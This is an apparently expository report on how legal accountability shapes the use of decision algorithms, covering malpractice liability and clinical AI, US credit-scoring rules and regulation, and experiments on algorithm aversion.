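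Damage caps are also a weak test of how fear of lawsuits affects doctors. A cap limits what the patient can win, but the doctor still faces the stress and publicity of being sued. *Defensive medicine tied to physician perceptions, not damage caps* (Schneider) describes a survey-based study that linked defensive practice to how worried doctors felt and found no link to caps. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) cites several studies in which doctors' sense of their own risk did not change when the law did. The military rule removes the lawsuit itself, which may be why its effect is easier to see. Studies that measure risk by the number of claims, which doctors may hear about from colleagues, also tend to find a stronger link with defensive practice. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk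 chest pain* found that emergency departments admitted more low-risk patients where claims were more common.

The two defensive responses push spending in opposite directions. When liability falls, a doctor may order fewer scans but return to risky operations, so total spending can stay flat or rise while both kinds of defensive behaviour decline. Paik and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for the higher spending they found, though they did not observe which services grew.

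The military study is the most convincing of these because it compares patients with and without the right to sue inside one health system. It supports an effect of a few per cent of spending, concentrated in testing, which is far smaller than one might expect from the "93% of doctors" figure.

### How far the comparison reaches

These studies are good evidence that accountability distorts decisions, but much weaker evidence that it hides them, because assurance behaviour usually leaves a fuller record. The file includes the needless scan, the specialist's letter and a note of the conversation. An outsider who later asks why the doctor sent the patient home has more evidence than if nobody had feared a lawsuit. One of the ten doctors Mansi and Riedl interviewed said they would feel much more comfortable prescribing a drug after documenting a specialist's view.

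In the extra documentation, a doctor worried about a lawsuit may record the reasons that sound best, but test results and timestamps are hard to alter afterwards. The extra work also seems to protect doctors from claims. The review that gives the 2.9% figure cites a study in which doctors with high hospital spending, averaging $39,379, had a 0.3% chance of a claim each year, compared with 1.5% for those averaging $19,725.

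Avoidance is the closer parallel to an organisation that drops an algorithm. A surgeon who stops performing a risky operation and an agency that switches off a scoring model are both giving up an activity that exposes them to blame. Avoidance is also harder to audit, because there is no operation record for a patient the surgeon never accepted. An investigator would need many cases, as in a statistical audit of a loan officer, to notice that the surgeon's patients had become healthier or that the county's patients were travelling further.

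The parallel with surgeons breaks down because an agency that switches off a model must still decide who gets the benefit. Its staff take over those decisions, and they have legal duties of their own. When a surgeon stops operating, another surgeon may or may not take over. The surgeon also escapes liability for the operations no longer performed, but the agency escapes liability only if the rules it faces are less strict for staff than for software.

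### What jurors make of a doctor who overrules the software

Legal scholars predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would discourage doctors from using AI, because a doctor who follows its advice to give an unusual treatment departs from standard care and risks liability if the patient is harmed. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in March 2020 with 2,000 US adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system advised either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the patient was harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

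Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new US participants, German adults and German hospital doctors. The doctors stood in for the experts that German courts appoint. The table shows the average ratings, and a higher rating means less risk of liability.

| Advice and response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
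| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In all four groups, participants gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the software's advice to give the standard dose and gave an unusual one instead. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the software. Among those who gave the standard dose, US participants in 2020 rated the one who had the AI's support 1.22 points higher than the one who had overruled it. The gap was the same for the non-standard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly stress that the original pattern held up, but by 2023 both US gaps had fallen to 0.42, about a third of their 2020 size.

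Neither experiment supports the prediction that jurors would punish doctors for following unusual AI advice. Rejecting that advice was no safer for doctors than following it. However, the vignettes left out the opposing expert witnesses that a real US jury would hear, and they covered only one cancer case, which can't represent all of medicine.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in NEJM AI, in which more than 1,300 lay participants judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it but the radiologist had not reported it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, calls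 this an "AI penalty".

When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the system's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result also helped protect the radiologist. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a 2026 follow-up by the same group in *Nature Health*, reports an experiment in which 282 people considered the case where the AI had correctly flagged the bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, 74.7% sided with the patient. That fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had first read it alone and then again with the AI. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a double reading also protects the radiologist when the AI misses something.

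The finding on double reading is the most useful one here for auditability. A hospital that adopts double reading to reduce its legal risk could store the radiologist's first opinion, the AI's output and the final report separately. An auditor could then distinguish real from nominal human review by checking how often radiologists change their minds after seeing the AI's output and whether the changes are improvements.

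### What doctors expect

Doctors' expectations about liability seem to differ from the mock jurors' judgments. Mansi and Riedl showed ten physicians a mock-up of a system that recommends drug doses and asked what could go wrong. All ten worried about relying on it without thinking, which could be negligent. Most said they would disregard the AI when it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. One thought that ignoring poor suggestions carried no risk ("no harm no foul"). The juror experiments suggest otherwise, at least for a doctor who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong.

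Ten interviews about a hypothetical system can't show how many doctors believe that overruling it protects them legally. But if doctors act on perceived risk, as the research on malpractice damage caps indicates, many could overrule good advice for legal protection they don't have.

One of the ten raised the concern that if the hospital logs each time a doctor accepts or rejects a recommendation, a patient's lawyer could later use the log in court. A doctor with that worry has a reason to avoid opening the AI, or to press the hospital to log less. Neither the interviews nor the experiments measured whether this happens. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, by contrast recommends that doctors write down why they accepted or rejected a recommendation.

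*Explainability matters* (2025) instead predicts blanket deference. If a doctor can't see why a system recommends something, the safest legal course is to comply every time, however accurate the system is. The juror ratings give this some support, especially for standard treatments. A doctor who always complied would be a reviewer in name only, partly because of malpractice law.

### Leaving the software out

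All of this concerns hospitals that already have an AI system. Tobia's and Tacconelli's teams both say their experiments can't show whether a hospital should install one. The radiology figures allow a rough calculation, assuming every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit. Without AI, jurors side with the patient in about 56% of cases. With AI, they do so in 50% of cases where the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, and in about 75% where the AI flagged it and the radiologist dismissed the flag. The average with AI passes 56% once dismissed flags make up about a quarter of the remaining misses. But a useful system also reduces the number of misses. Even if every remaining miss were a dismissed flag, the hospital would lose fewer cases as long as the AI had prevented just over a quarter of the misses that would have occurred without it.

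Not using AI is legally safe for now. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that because AI is not yet customary, failing to use it is not yet negligent. It also reports that NHS Resolution, which handles claims against England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI use is a possible factor. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a doctor who does not defer to an available AI system is not automatically negligent, even if the system outperforms the average doctor. This could change, as it did with back scans. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* predicts that doctors may face liability for ignoring AI once it becomes part of standard care.

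A rule that adds liability only when a doctor uses a tool gives doctors a clearer reason to avoid the tool, and the United States has such a rule. Since 2024 a federal regulation, § 92.210, has barred healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through decision tools on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use those traits and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The regulation covers paper flowcharts and calculators as well as AI. It was still in force in October 2026, although a presidential order directs agencies to give low priority to discrimination claims over practices that are neutral on their face but have unequal effects.

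Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, built a mathematical model of how such a rule might work. A doctor must choose between two treatments, is more or less sure which is right, and can consult an AI that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients. If the doctor follows a wrong recommendation for one of those patients, the doctor pays a liability cost. In a simplified version, the doctor consults the AI when

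*b*(*ρ* − *m*) > *c* + *ℓ*(1 − *ρ*)

Here *b* is the benefit of the right treatment, *ρ* is the AI's accuracy for that patient's group, *m* is the doctor's confidence in the option that looks better, *c* is the cost of consulting, and *ℓ* is the liability cost. The left side is the expected gain from better advice, and the right side is the cost of getting it, including possible liability for a mistake.

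With invented values of *b* = 100, *ρ* = 0.8 and *c* = 2, a doctor with no liability consults the AI whenever *m* is below 78%. If *ℓ* is 50, the expected liability is 10, and the doctor consults only when *m* is below 68%. If doctors' initial judgements are spread evenly between certainty for one treatment and certainty for the other, as Luan and colleagues assume, AI use for the disadvantaged group falls from 56% of patients to 36%. Liability therefore returns a fifth of the group to the doctor's unaided judgement. The change affects only the people the rule is meant to protect, because the liability doesn't apply to the advantaged group.

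In the full model, the company that makes the AI also responds to rising liability. It invests more in accuracy for the disadvantaged group, and eventually switches to a design that is equally accurate for both groups, which removes this liability. In the simplified version, raising *ρ* to 0.9 for the disadvantaged group brings AI use back up to 66% of patients, even with *ℓ* at 50. A moderate penalty can therefore drive doctors away from a tool that a heavier penalty would lead the company to fix. Luan and colleagues also show that requiring equal accuracy can leave both groups worse off, because the company may meet the requirement mainly by lowering accuracy for the advantaged group.

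These results follow from the model's assumptions, and Luan and colleagues did not observe what doctors have done since the regulation took effect. They report that US regulators had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices by June 2026 and that hospitals have adopted them unevenly.

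## Credit scoring in the United States since 1974

Consumer lending in the United States seems to contradict the warning. Since the 1970s, federal law has required lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and over the same decades lenders replaced much of their loan officers' judgement with formulas. Unlike the healthcare rule on decision tools, this duty applies whether a person or a formula makes the decision.

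### Lending before the law

In judgmental lending, a loan officer assesses each application without a statistical score. *Do We Still Need the Equal Credit Opportunity Act?* (Ritter, 2012) describes how this worked in the early 1970s. Officers combined the credit report with other facts and opinions, often including the applicant's income, sex, age, personal history, references and "reputation". Congress heard that lenders often made single, divorced or widowed women find a male relative to co-sign a mortgage. Many lenders counted half or less of a working woman's wage, some even when she was the main earner. Black applicants had considerable difficulty getting credit at all.

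A few lenders already used what they called score cards, but these had little to do with statistics. The officer gave each factor a number and added the numbers up. The cards were meant to teach inexperienced staff to do deliberately what an experienced analyst did without thinking.

Judgmental lending mattered more each year because Americans were borrowing more. Ritter reports that consumer debt grew from just under $7 billion in 1945, or about $50 a person, to over $100 billion in 1967, or about $500 a person. A national commission on consumer finance held hearings and collected many accounts of women who had trouble getting credit. In its 1972 report, the commission did not rule out that income differences explained racial differences in credit offers.

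### A duty that covers officers and formulas

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of October 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. One appeals court later called the duty to give reasons perhaps the most significant provision of the 1976 amendments.

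The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) gives two aims for requiring lenders to explain refusals. Lenders who know they must give a reason should be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants who know the reason can improve their position or correct a mistake. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* reprints Congress's examples of such reasons, any of which a loan officer could have cited: a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and already stretched finances.

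Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules for applying the Act, a lender may not explain a denial only by saying that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or policies, as an officer might write. Nor may it say only that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score", as a lender using a formula might write.

The regulation does treat formulas differently in one respect. It defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically" from key attributes, according to the text republished by Lexaris. To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", the system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, and the lender must validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it from time to time. The law treats any other system as judgmental, which would include the homemade score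 cards of the early 1970s.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) explains that a system validated to this standard may use age to predict repayment, provided that age never counts against anyone 62 or over. The law therefore gives lenders an incentive to test their formulas, which is roughly the opposite of the pressure the critics describe.

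Nor can a lender shed the duty by putting a person behind the formula. The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B sets out what happens when a lender uses both:

| How the lender refused | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The score was too low | The factors in the score |
| The score passed, but an officer refused | The factors the officer reviewed, even if the score also used them |
| The score fell in a grey band, and an officer then refused | Both the score and the officer's review |
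| One fact triggered automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy | That fact |

US lenders must send the notice however much a human is involved in the decision, although the degree of involvement changes what the notice contains. In the EU, human involvement matters so much legally that its top court had to rule in the SCHUFA case on when a credit score is itself an automated decision.

### An officer's mistake in court

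In April 1979 a Missouri woman named Sayers agreed to buy a 1976 Cadillac and applied to General Motors' finance company for a loan. A credit supervisor read her credit report, which showed many late payments and the code "CLA" on an account she held jointly with her husband. The code meant that the account had gone to a collection agency, but the supervisor took it to mean a lawsuit. The refusal letter therefore gave two reasons, "delinquent credit obligations" and "foreclosure, repossession, suit or bankruptcy".

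Sayers and her husband looked through her file at the credit bureau and found nothing that matched the second reason. They then went to the lender's office, where an employee checked the file and admitted the mistake but rudely refused to reconsider the loan or discuss it.

In *Sayers v. General Motors Acceptance Corp* (1981), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri excused the lender's original error as inadvertent, but held that the lender broke the law by refusing to correct it. Sayers had lost no money, because the lender would have refused the loan anyway, but the court awarded her $500 for embarrassment and humiliation, $500 in punitive damages, and lawyers' fees. The court also held that a stated reason must have some basis in fact, so the lender could not rely on the supervisor's sincere belief as a defence.

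Her claim of discrimination failed. She produced the files of about 25 men who had also paid late and had still received loans. The lender answered that each man, unlike her, had either dealt with the company before or would own a large share of the car from the start. The court accepted this as business judgement.

The notice let Sayers check the reference to a lawsuit in an afternoon, because it was a fact about a document. The findings mention no written record of how the supervisor weighed late payments against a stake in the car, and the lender explained this at trial two years later. The refusal letter did not mention her small stake in the car, which supposedly set her apart from some of the men. If the lender had used a scorecard, the weights would have existed before she applied, and her lawyer could have scored her file and the men's with the same formula.

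The court noted that lenders may not ask about race, sex or marital status except on home loans, so a rejected applicant can seldom get the statistics needed to show a pattern of discrimination.

### A scorecard refusal, worked through

A scorecard adds up points for an applicant's attributes and compares the total with a cut-off. Suppose a car lender scores applicants on four factors, for a combined maximum of 230 points, and approves anyone with 200 or more. An applicant gets 35 of 80 points for recent borrowing, 25 of 60 for time at the current address, 40 of 50 for income and 30 of 40 for the age of the car. The total is 130, so the lender refuses the loan.

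The lender can find the reasons by ranking the factors by points lost. The applicant lost 45 points on recent borrowing, 35 on time at address, and 10 each on income and the car. If the lender names two reasons, they are recent borrowing and time at address.

The CFPB's commentary does not mention this method. Its two examples compare the applicant's scores with averages, not the maximum. One uses the averages of people who only just passed, and the other uses those of all applicants. The table applies both, with invented averages.

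| Factor | Applicant | Points lost from maximum | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent borrowing | 35 | 45 | 66 | 31 | 40 | 5 |
| Time at address | 25 | 35 | 54 | 29 | 45 | 20 |
| Income | 40 | 10 | 44 | 4 | 41 | 1 |
| Age of car | 30 | 10 | 38 | 8 | 36 | 6 |
| Total | 130 | 100 | 202 | 72 | 162 | 32 |

Comparing the applicant with people who narrowly passed again gives recent borrowing and time at address as the top two reasons. A comparison with all applicants gives time at address and the age of the car, because most applicants score badly on recent borrowing and this applicant's score on it is close to typical. The lender may use either list, or any other method whose results are substantially similar to one of them, so ranking by lost points is acceptable here.

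Measuring lost points from the maximum doesn't always give the same ranking as measuring from the averages of people who just pass. With a cut-off of 200 out of 230, the rankings are much the same, because people who just pass have lost only about 30 points across all four factors. With a cut-off of 150, they would have lost about 80 points, perhaps 50 of them for recent borrowing. This applicant lost 45 points there, fewer than they did, but ranking by lost points would still put recent borrowing first. A lender that wants to use the simpler method has to calculate the averages at least once to know whether the results match.

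The letter is also less useful to the applicant than Congress hoped. A perfect mark for recent borrowing would raise the total to 175, and a perfect mark for address would raise it to 165. The applicant would need both, for a total of 210, to get the loan. But the lender needn't disclose how many points the applicant lost on each factor, so someone who clears their recent debts and applies again may be refused a second time.

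Many lenders buy a ready-made credit score instead of building their own. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires them to disclose the key factors that lowered a score they used. According to the CFPB's commentary, listing those factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which also requires the lender to give the specific reasons for its own decision.

### Why scoring spread

The law may have caused the move from officers to formulas, since a computer can print the two largest shortfalls on every letter while an officer has to write each explanation by hand. Validated formulas could also use age, and a lender that scores everyone the same way can more easily defend itself against a claim like Sayers's.

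The timing doesn't fit well, though. According to the Federal Reserve Board, most national lenders were already using scoring widely by the 1970s, after a slow start. Scoring grew greatly in the 1980s, when Fair Isaac (the company behind the FICO score) and others began selling general-purpose scores built from the credit bureaus' records. Sayers's lender, a national company, still had a supervisor read her file in 1979, three years after Congress passed the amendments.

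The Board gives mostly commercial reasons for the spread of credit scoring. Manual assessment took time and therefore money, whereas a scoring system is expensive to develop but cheap to run. Scores let lenders decide quickly, judge people far from their branches and identify likely customers at rival lenders. They also gave investors a standard measure of the loans they bought, since an investor buying a thousand loans can't interview the officers who made them. This gave lenders access to cheaper money in the capital markets.

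No one can say exactly how much the Act contributed to the spread of credit scoring, because it took effect for every lender at once and left no comparison group. Lenders' commercial reasons for adopting scoring look sufficient to explain its spread even without the Act. The safer conclusion is that the duty to explain did not stop scoring from spreading. A formula was cheaper than a loan officer and let lenders meet that duty at least as easily.

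### What the Federal Reserve found in 2007

Congress ordered the 2007 study because it worried that scoring might hurt minority borrowers. The Federal Reserve Board took the June 2003 credit records of 301,536 anonymous people and matched them to their race, sex and age in Social Security files, which most lenders are not allowed to do. It then checked which people had fallen seriously behind on a debt by December 2004.

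The Board converted the scores to ranks from 1 to 100, where 50 is the middle of the population. The averages differed widely.

| Group | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Asian | 54.8 |
| Non-Hispanic white | 54.0 |
| Hispanic | 38.2 |
| Black | 25.6 |
| Under 30 | 34.3 |
| 62 or older | 68.1 |

When the Board accounted for age, sex, marital status and neighbourhood characteristics, including income, more than half of the credit score gap between black and white people disappeared, as did about three-quarters of the gap for Hispanic people. Much of the difference in scores is therefore associated with differences in circumstances, which may themselves reflect past discrimination.

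The scores predicted repayment within every group, but they were not equally accurate across groups. Black borrowers fell behind on payments more often than other people with the same score, while Asians and recent immigrants fell behind less often. The scores therefore understated how reliable some immigrants were, and a lender that relied on the score alone would wrongly turn some of them away.

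The Board concluded that scoring makes decisions more consistent than judgement does, because loan officers differ in their experience and in the weight they give each factor. This is plausible, but the Board's study didn't measure how officers decided. It relied on public comments, earlier research and reasoning about how a formula works. The Board also found that both methods "tend to be opaque processes", because vendors keep their formulas secret and officers don't follow a formula.

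It is also unclear who gained from scoring. The Board compared national surveys of family finances from 1983 and 2004 and found that the share of families with debts had risen in nearly every group, while the differences between groups had barely changed or had widened. Bank deregulation and other changes took place in the same years, so the surveys can't isolate the effect of scoring.

The study was an audit that would have been impossible under judgmental lending, because nobody could have reconstructed the judgement of thousands of loan officers from their files. The Federal Reserve Board started with 312 items in the credit records, built its own model from the 19 that best predicted repayment, and matched the performance of commercial scores. Its method is public.

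### The discretion that survived

Lenders can still override a credit score by approving an applicant who failed or refusing one who passed. The Federal Reserve Board named overrides as one way that unequal treatment could return, along with applying scores unevenly and ignoring them altogether.

Among people with similar scores in the Board's data, black and Hispanic applicants seemed to face somewhat more refusals, and black borrowers paid higher interest in every type of loan for which the Board could estimate a rate. But credit files don't record refusals, so the Board inferred one whenever a person had a credit inquiry and no new loan. The files also lacked wealth and employment history, which lenders may have seen. The gaps could come from biased overrides of the score, legitimate information missing from the files, or both.

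A lender that keeps every applicant's score can distinguish disparities in scorecard results from disparities in officers' overrides far better than a lender that never had scores. Suppose 1,000 people from each of groups A and B apply, and 600 from each pass the scorecard. Officers then approve 40 of the 400 who failed in group A (10%) and 20 of the 400 who failed in group B (5%). Overall approval rates are 64% and 62%. The impact ratio, which is group B's rate divided by group A's, is 0.97 overall, far above the usual warning line of 0.8, but 0.5 among overrides alone.

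By the usual formula for comparing two rates, an examiner who has only the final decisions needs about 9,130 applicants per group to detect a gap between 64% and 62%. An examiner who can pick out the people who failed the score needs about 430 of them per group, or roughly 1,080 applicants per group. With the score, the examiner can detect a biased officer from about an eighth as many applicants, because the decisions in which the officer played no part can be excluded.

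### Machine learning and the CFPB's circular

A traditional scorecard has a fixed table of points, so the ranking in the worked example takes seconds. Machine-learning models may combine hundreds of inputs, and the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so there is no table for looking up the points lost. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on whether lenders may use such models if they can't identify the reasons for a refusal.

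The CFPB answered that a lender can't excuse itself by saying it doesn't understand its own method. The CFPB was also wary of software that explains a model after the fact, because such explanations approximate the model. A lender has to be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular among the documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the sample forms that lenders use for notices. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* reports that the agency called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" while it reviewed its guidance.

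The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circular interpreted rules that remain in force. Regulation B still rejects a low score as a sufficient reason, and the CFPB's commentary still requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with an opaque model therefore still faces the legal risk the circular warned about, though it may have more room to argue that an approximate explanation is accurate enough.

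### The end of the effects test

For decades Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate if a practice harmed one group more than others and the lender couldn't justify it. In April 2026 the CFPB amended the regulation's rules on such unintended effects, on discouraging people from applying, and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups (CFPB, 2026). *12 CFR Part 1002* now records the agency's position that the Act does not recognise liability for unintended effects. The amendments do not change the notice duty.

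The change took effect on 21 July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that fair-housing groups and two companies sued in May but did not ask the court to block the rule in the meantime, and that written arguments will run until January 2027. A second lawsuit followed on 29 October. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund, announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

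This change weakened audits by removing an accountability rule, whereas the warning concerns the harm from imposing such rules. The main advantage of formulas over people is that they can be tested in bulk, and the effects test gave the results much of their legal force. Until July, a regulator who found that the points a model gave for addresses reduced one group's approvals could have asked the lender to justify them under Regulation B, and asked whether another model would do the job with a smaller gap. Now the regulator has to show intent, which a record of the model's inputs may not reveal.

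Lenders thus have less to fear from testing their models and less reason to abandon them, but also less reason to run the tests. If the courts uphold the rule, decisions may stay with algorithms while oversight of those algorithms gets worse.

### Model-risk guidance

Bank supervisors make separate demands that do single out algorithms. From 2011 the main document was SR 11-7, which set out how banks should manage the risk of relying on faulty models. The Federal Reserve Board's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2.

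The new guidance keeps "effective challenge", meaning that independent experts with enough standing to force changes should criticise a model throughout its life. It is more relaxed in other ways. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and where examining the theory behind a model is impractical, the guidance permits measures of interpretability or comparison with other models. The guidance isn't binding, but supervisors can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

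A bank could escape the guidance by going back to loan officers, but it could also escape in other ways.

| Who or what decides | Covered by SR 26-2? | Must the lender give reasons for refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical or machine-learning model at a large bank | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed list of rules with no statistical basis | No | Yes |
| Generative AI | No | Yes |
| Loan officer | No | Yes |
| Any model at a bank with $30 billion or less | Usually not | Yes |

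A fixed list of rules is easier to audit than a machine-learning model or a loan officer, so a bank that switched to fixed rules to avoid the Federal Reserve's guidance would make its decisions more open and probably less accurate. A switch to generative AI is more worrying. The Federal Reserve left it out of the guidance because it is new and changing fast, and told banks to decide for themselves what controls it needs. A bank could therefore replace a well-documented scorecard with a language model, face lighter expectations, and make decisions that are harder to reproduce.

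### Simpler models or loan officers

A lender that finds a complex model hard to explain can choose a simpler one, and regulators could require this. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask when such a requirement makes sense. In their model, a lender builds a prediction formula, and a regulator with somewhat different goals oversees it. The regulator can't take in the whole formula and sees only a short summary that uses a few key variables in place of hundreds.

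The regulator can require a formula simple enough to read in full, which prevents the lender from concealing how it works but makes predictions worse. Or it can allow a complex formula and reject it if the summary looks wrong. Blattner and colleagues prove that requiring a simple formula can be best only if the regulator's ideal formula is easier to describe in simple terms than the difference between that formula and the one the lender would choose.

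Suppose the ideal formula needs 500 inputs, and the lender's version differs from it only in that it gives too much weight to time at address. Banning complex formulas would lose most of the accuracy to fix one input, when the regulator could check that input instead. But if the ideal formula is close to a four-factor scorecard, and the lender's version differs from it in hundreds of small ways that no summary would catch, requiring a simple formula is the better rule.

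They also tested the idea on credit bureau data. They trained a complex formula with over 500 inputs on more than 200,000 borrowers, then compared outcomes under different kinds of oversight. An unconstrained lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants.

| Oversight | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 points |
| Very simple formula required | 3.5 points |
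| Complex formula, summary of its average behaviour | 0.9 points |
| Complex formula, summary aimed at group differences | Close to zero |

The very simple formula was also much worse at predicting who would repay. The summary aimed at group differences did best because it used the variables most closely tied to those differences, while the general summary used the variables that best described the whole formula.

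This is a good argument against a blanket requirement for simple models, but it has limits. The simple formula was a regression on a few variables, cruder than the Federal Reserve Board's scorecards, which matched commercial scores using 19 items. The test therefore probably exaggerates what a lender gives up by using a good scorecard. The argument also assumes a regulator that wants to reduce group differences, but since July 2026 the CFPB can no longer use the effects test to do so under Regulation B. A summary that satisfies a regulator can also be wrong about a particular refusal. Sayers was owed an accurate reason for her own case, which a description of a formula's general tendencies doesn't supply.

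Blattner and colleagues simulated a lender, so their results don't show what real lenders chose, and there is little evidence on that. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* suggests that the notice rules may favour simpler models, and Black and colleagues found that lenders adjusted their existing models. Neither reports a lender that went back to loan officers because of a duty to explain. The interviews would probably have missed such a lender, since they covered people who work with lending models.

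Cost is another reason to doubt that many lenders switched from models to loan officers. If an officer spends 20 minutes on each application and earns $45 an hour, each decision costs $15. A lender with 100,000 applications a year would pay $1.5 million a year to avoid the expense of validating a model, and its refusal letters would still need specific reasons. For a specialised portfolio with 1,000 applications, officers would cost $15,000 and validation might cost more. But the Federal Reserve's guidance already reduces the work required for such portfolios, because a bank may class a model with little exposure as immaterial and do little more than list it and monitor its performance.

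## Algorithm aversion: experiments on when people reject algorithms

Courts and new laws forced out only a minority of the abandoned algorithms that Johnson and colleagues counted. Owners may have dropped some of the others because they stopped trusting them. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs as well or better. It can arise without any legal duty, so it might explain some of the returns to human decision-making that critics blame on regulation.

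### Watching a model make mistakes

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played a business school admissions officer.

1. Participants learned that they would read real applications from past students and predict how each student had ranked among classmates, on a measure that combined grades, reputation and later career. Analysts had built a statistical model that made the same predictions from the same information.
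2. The researchers split participants at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw the true results. Another saw the model's 15 predictions and the true results. A third saw both sets, and the fourth skipped this stage.
3. Participants chose whether their own predictions or the model's would set their pay for the next ten students. Each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

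The model's predictions would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. But people who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on their own predictions.

The bonuses imply that the model's predictions were within 5 percentiles of the actual result about 18% of the time. People who had seen no results guessed 47%, and people who had watched only the model guessed 28%. But the second group expected their own predictions to be that accurate 33% of the time, when the average participant managed this about 14% of the time. Watching the model gave people a more accurate view of it but led them to a worse choice, because they were still too optimistic about themselves.

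In two more experiments, with 410 and 1,036 online participants, people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Their average error was nearly twice the model's. Watching the model perform still made people less likely to bet on it, but the effect was weaker. In the larger experiment, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right, 63% of those who had not watched it bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

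In the last experiment, 354 people chose between the model's predictions and another participant's. This is closer to the choice a manager makes between a model and the staff. Once again, watching the model made people less likely to choose it, although they bet on it more often than people in the first experiment, who were choosing between the model and themselves.

### A little control

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), a follow-up by the same team, tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its predictions. Participants predicted 20 school students' percentiles on a maths test and learned that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between their own predictions and the model's, unchanged. Others could choose the model and then adjust each prediction by a limited amount.

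*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 280 online participants, who predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day. The table shows how many people chose the model in each version.

| Task | Permitted change | Chose fixed model | Chose adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths scores, laboratory | 10 percentiles | 32% | 76% |
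| Maths scores, online | 10 percentiles | 47% | 71% |
| Maths scores, online | 5 percentiles | 47% | 71% |
| Maths scores, online | 2 percentiles | 47% | 68% |
| Bike rentals, online | 50 bikes | 51% | 74% |

People wanted some control but cared little how much. Those who could change the maths predictions by up to 2 percentiles changed them by 1.33 on average, which is small compared with the model's typical error of 17.5. People also wanted control over predictions made by humans. When Dietvorst and colleagues offered another person's predictions instead of the model's, letting participants adjust them raised the share who accepted them from 21% to 41%. In the same experiment, the right to adjust raised acceptance of the algorithm's predictions from 46% to 69%.

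People were also still willing to use an adjustable model after seeing their errors. In another experiment, 818 people made ten predictions, saw how far off they had been, and chose a method for ten more. More than 80% of each group used the model in some way. People who chose to adjust it by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust it without limit and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. Because people chose their own method, better forecasters may have picked the better methods.

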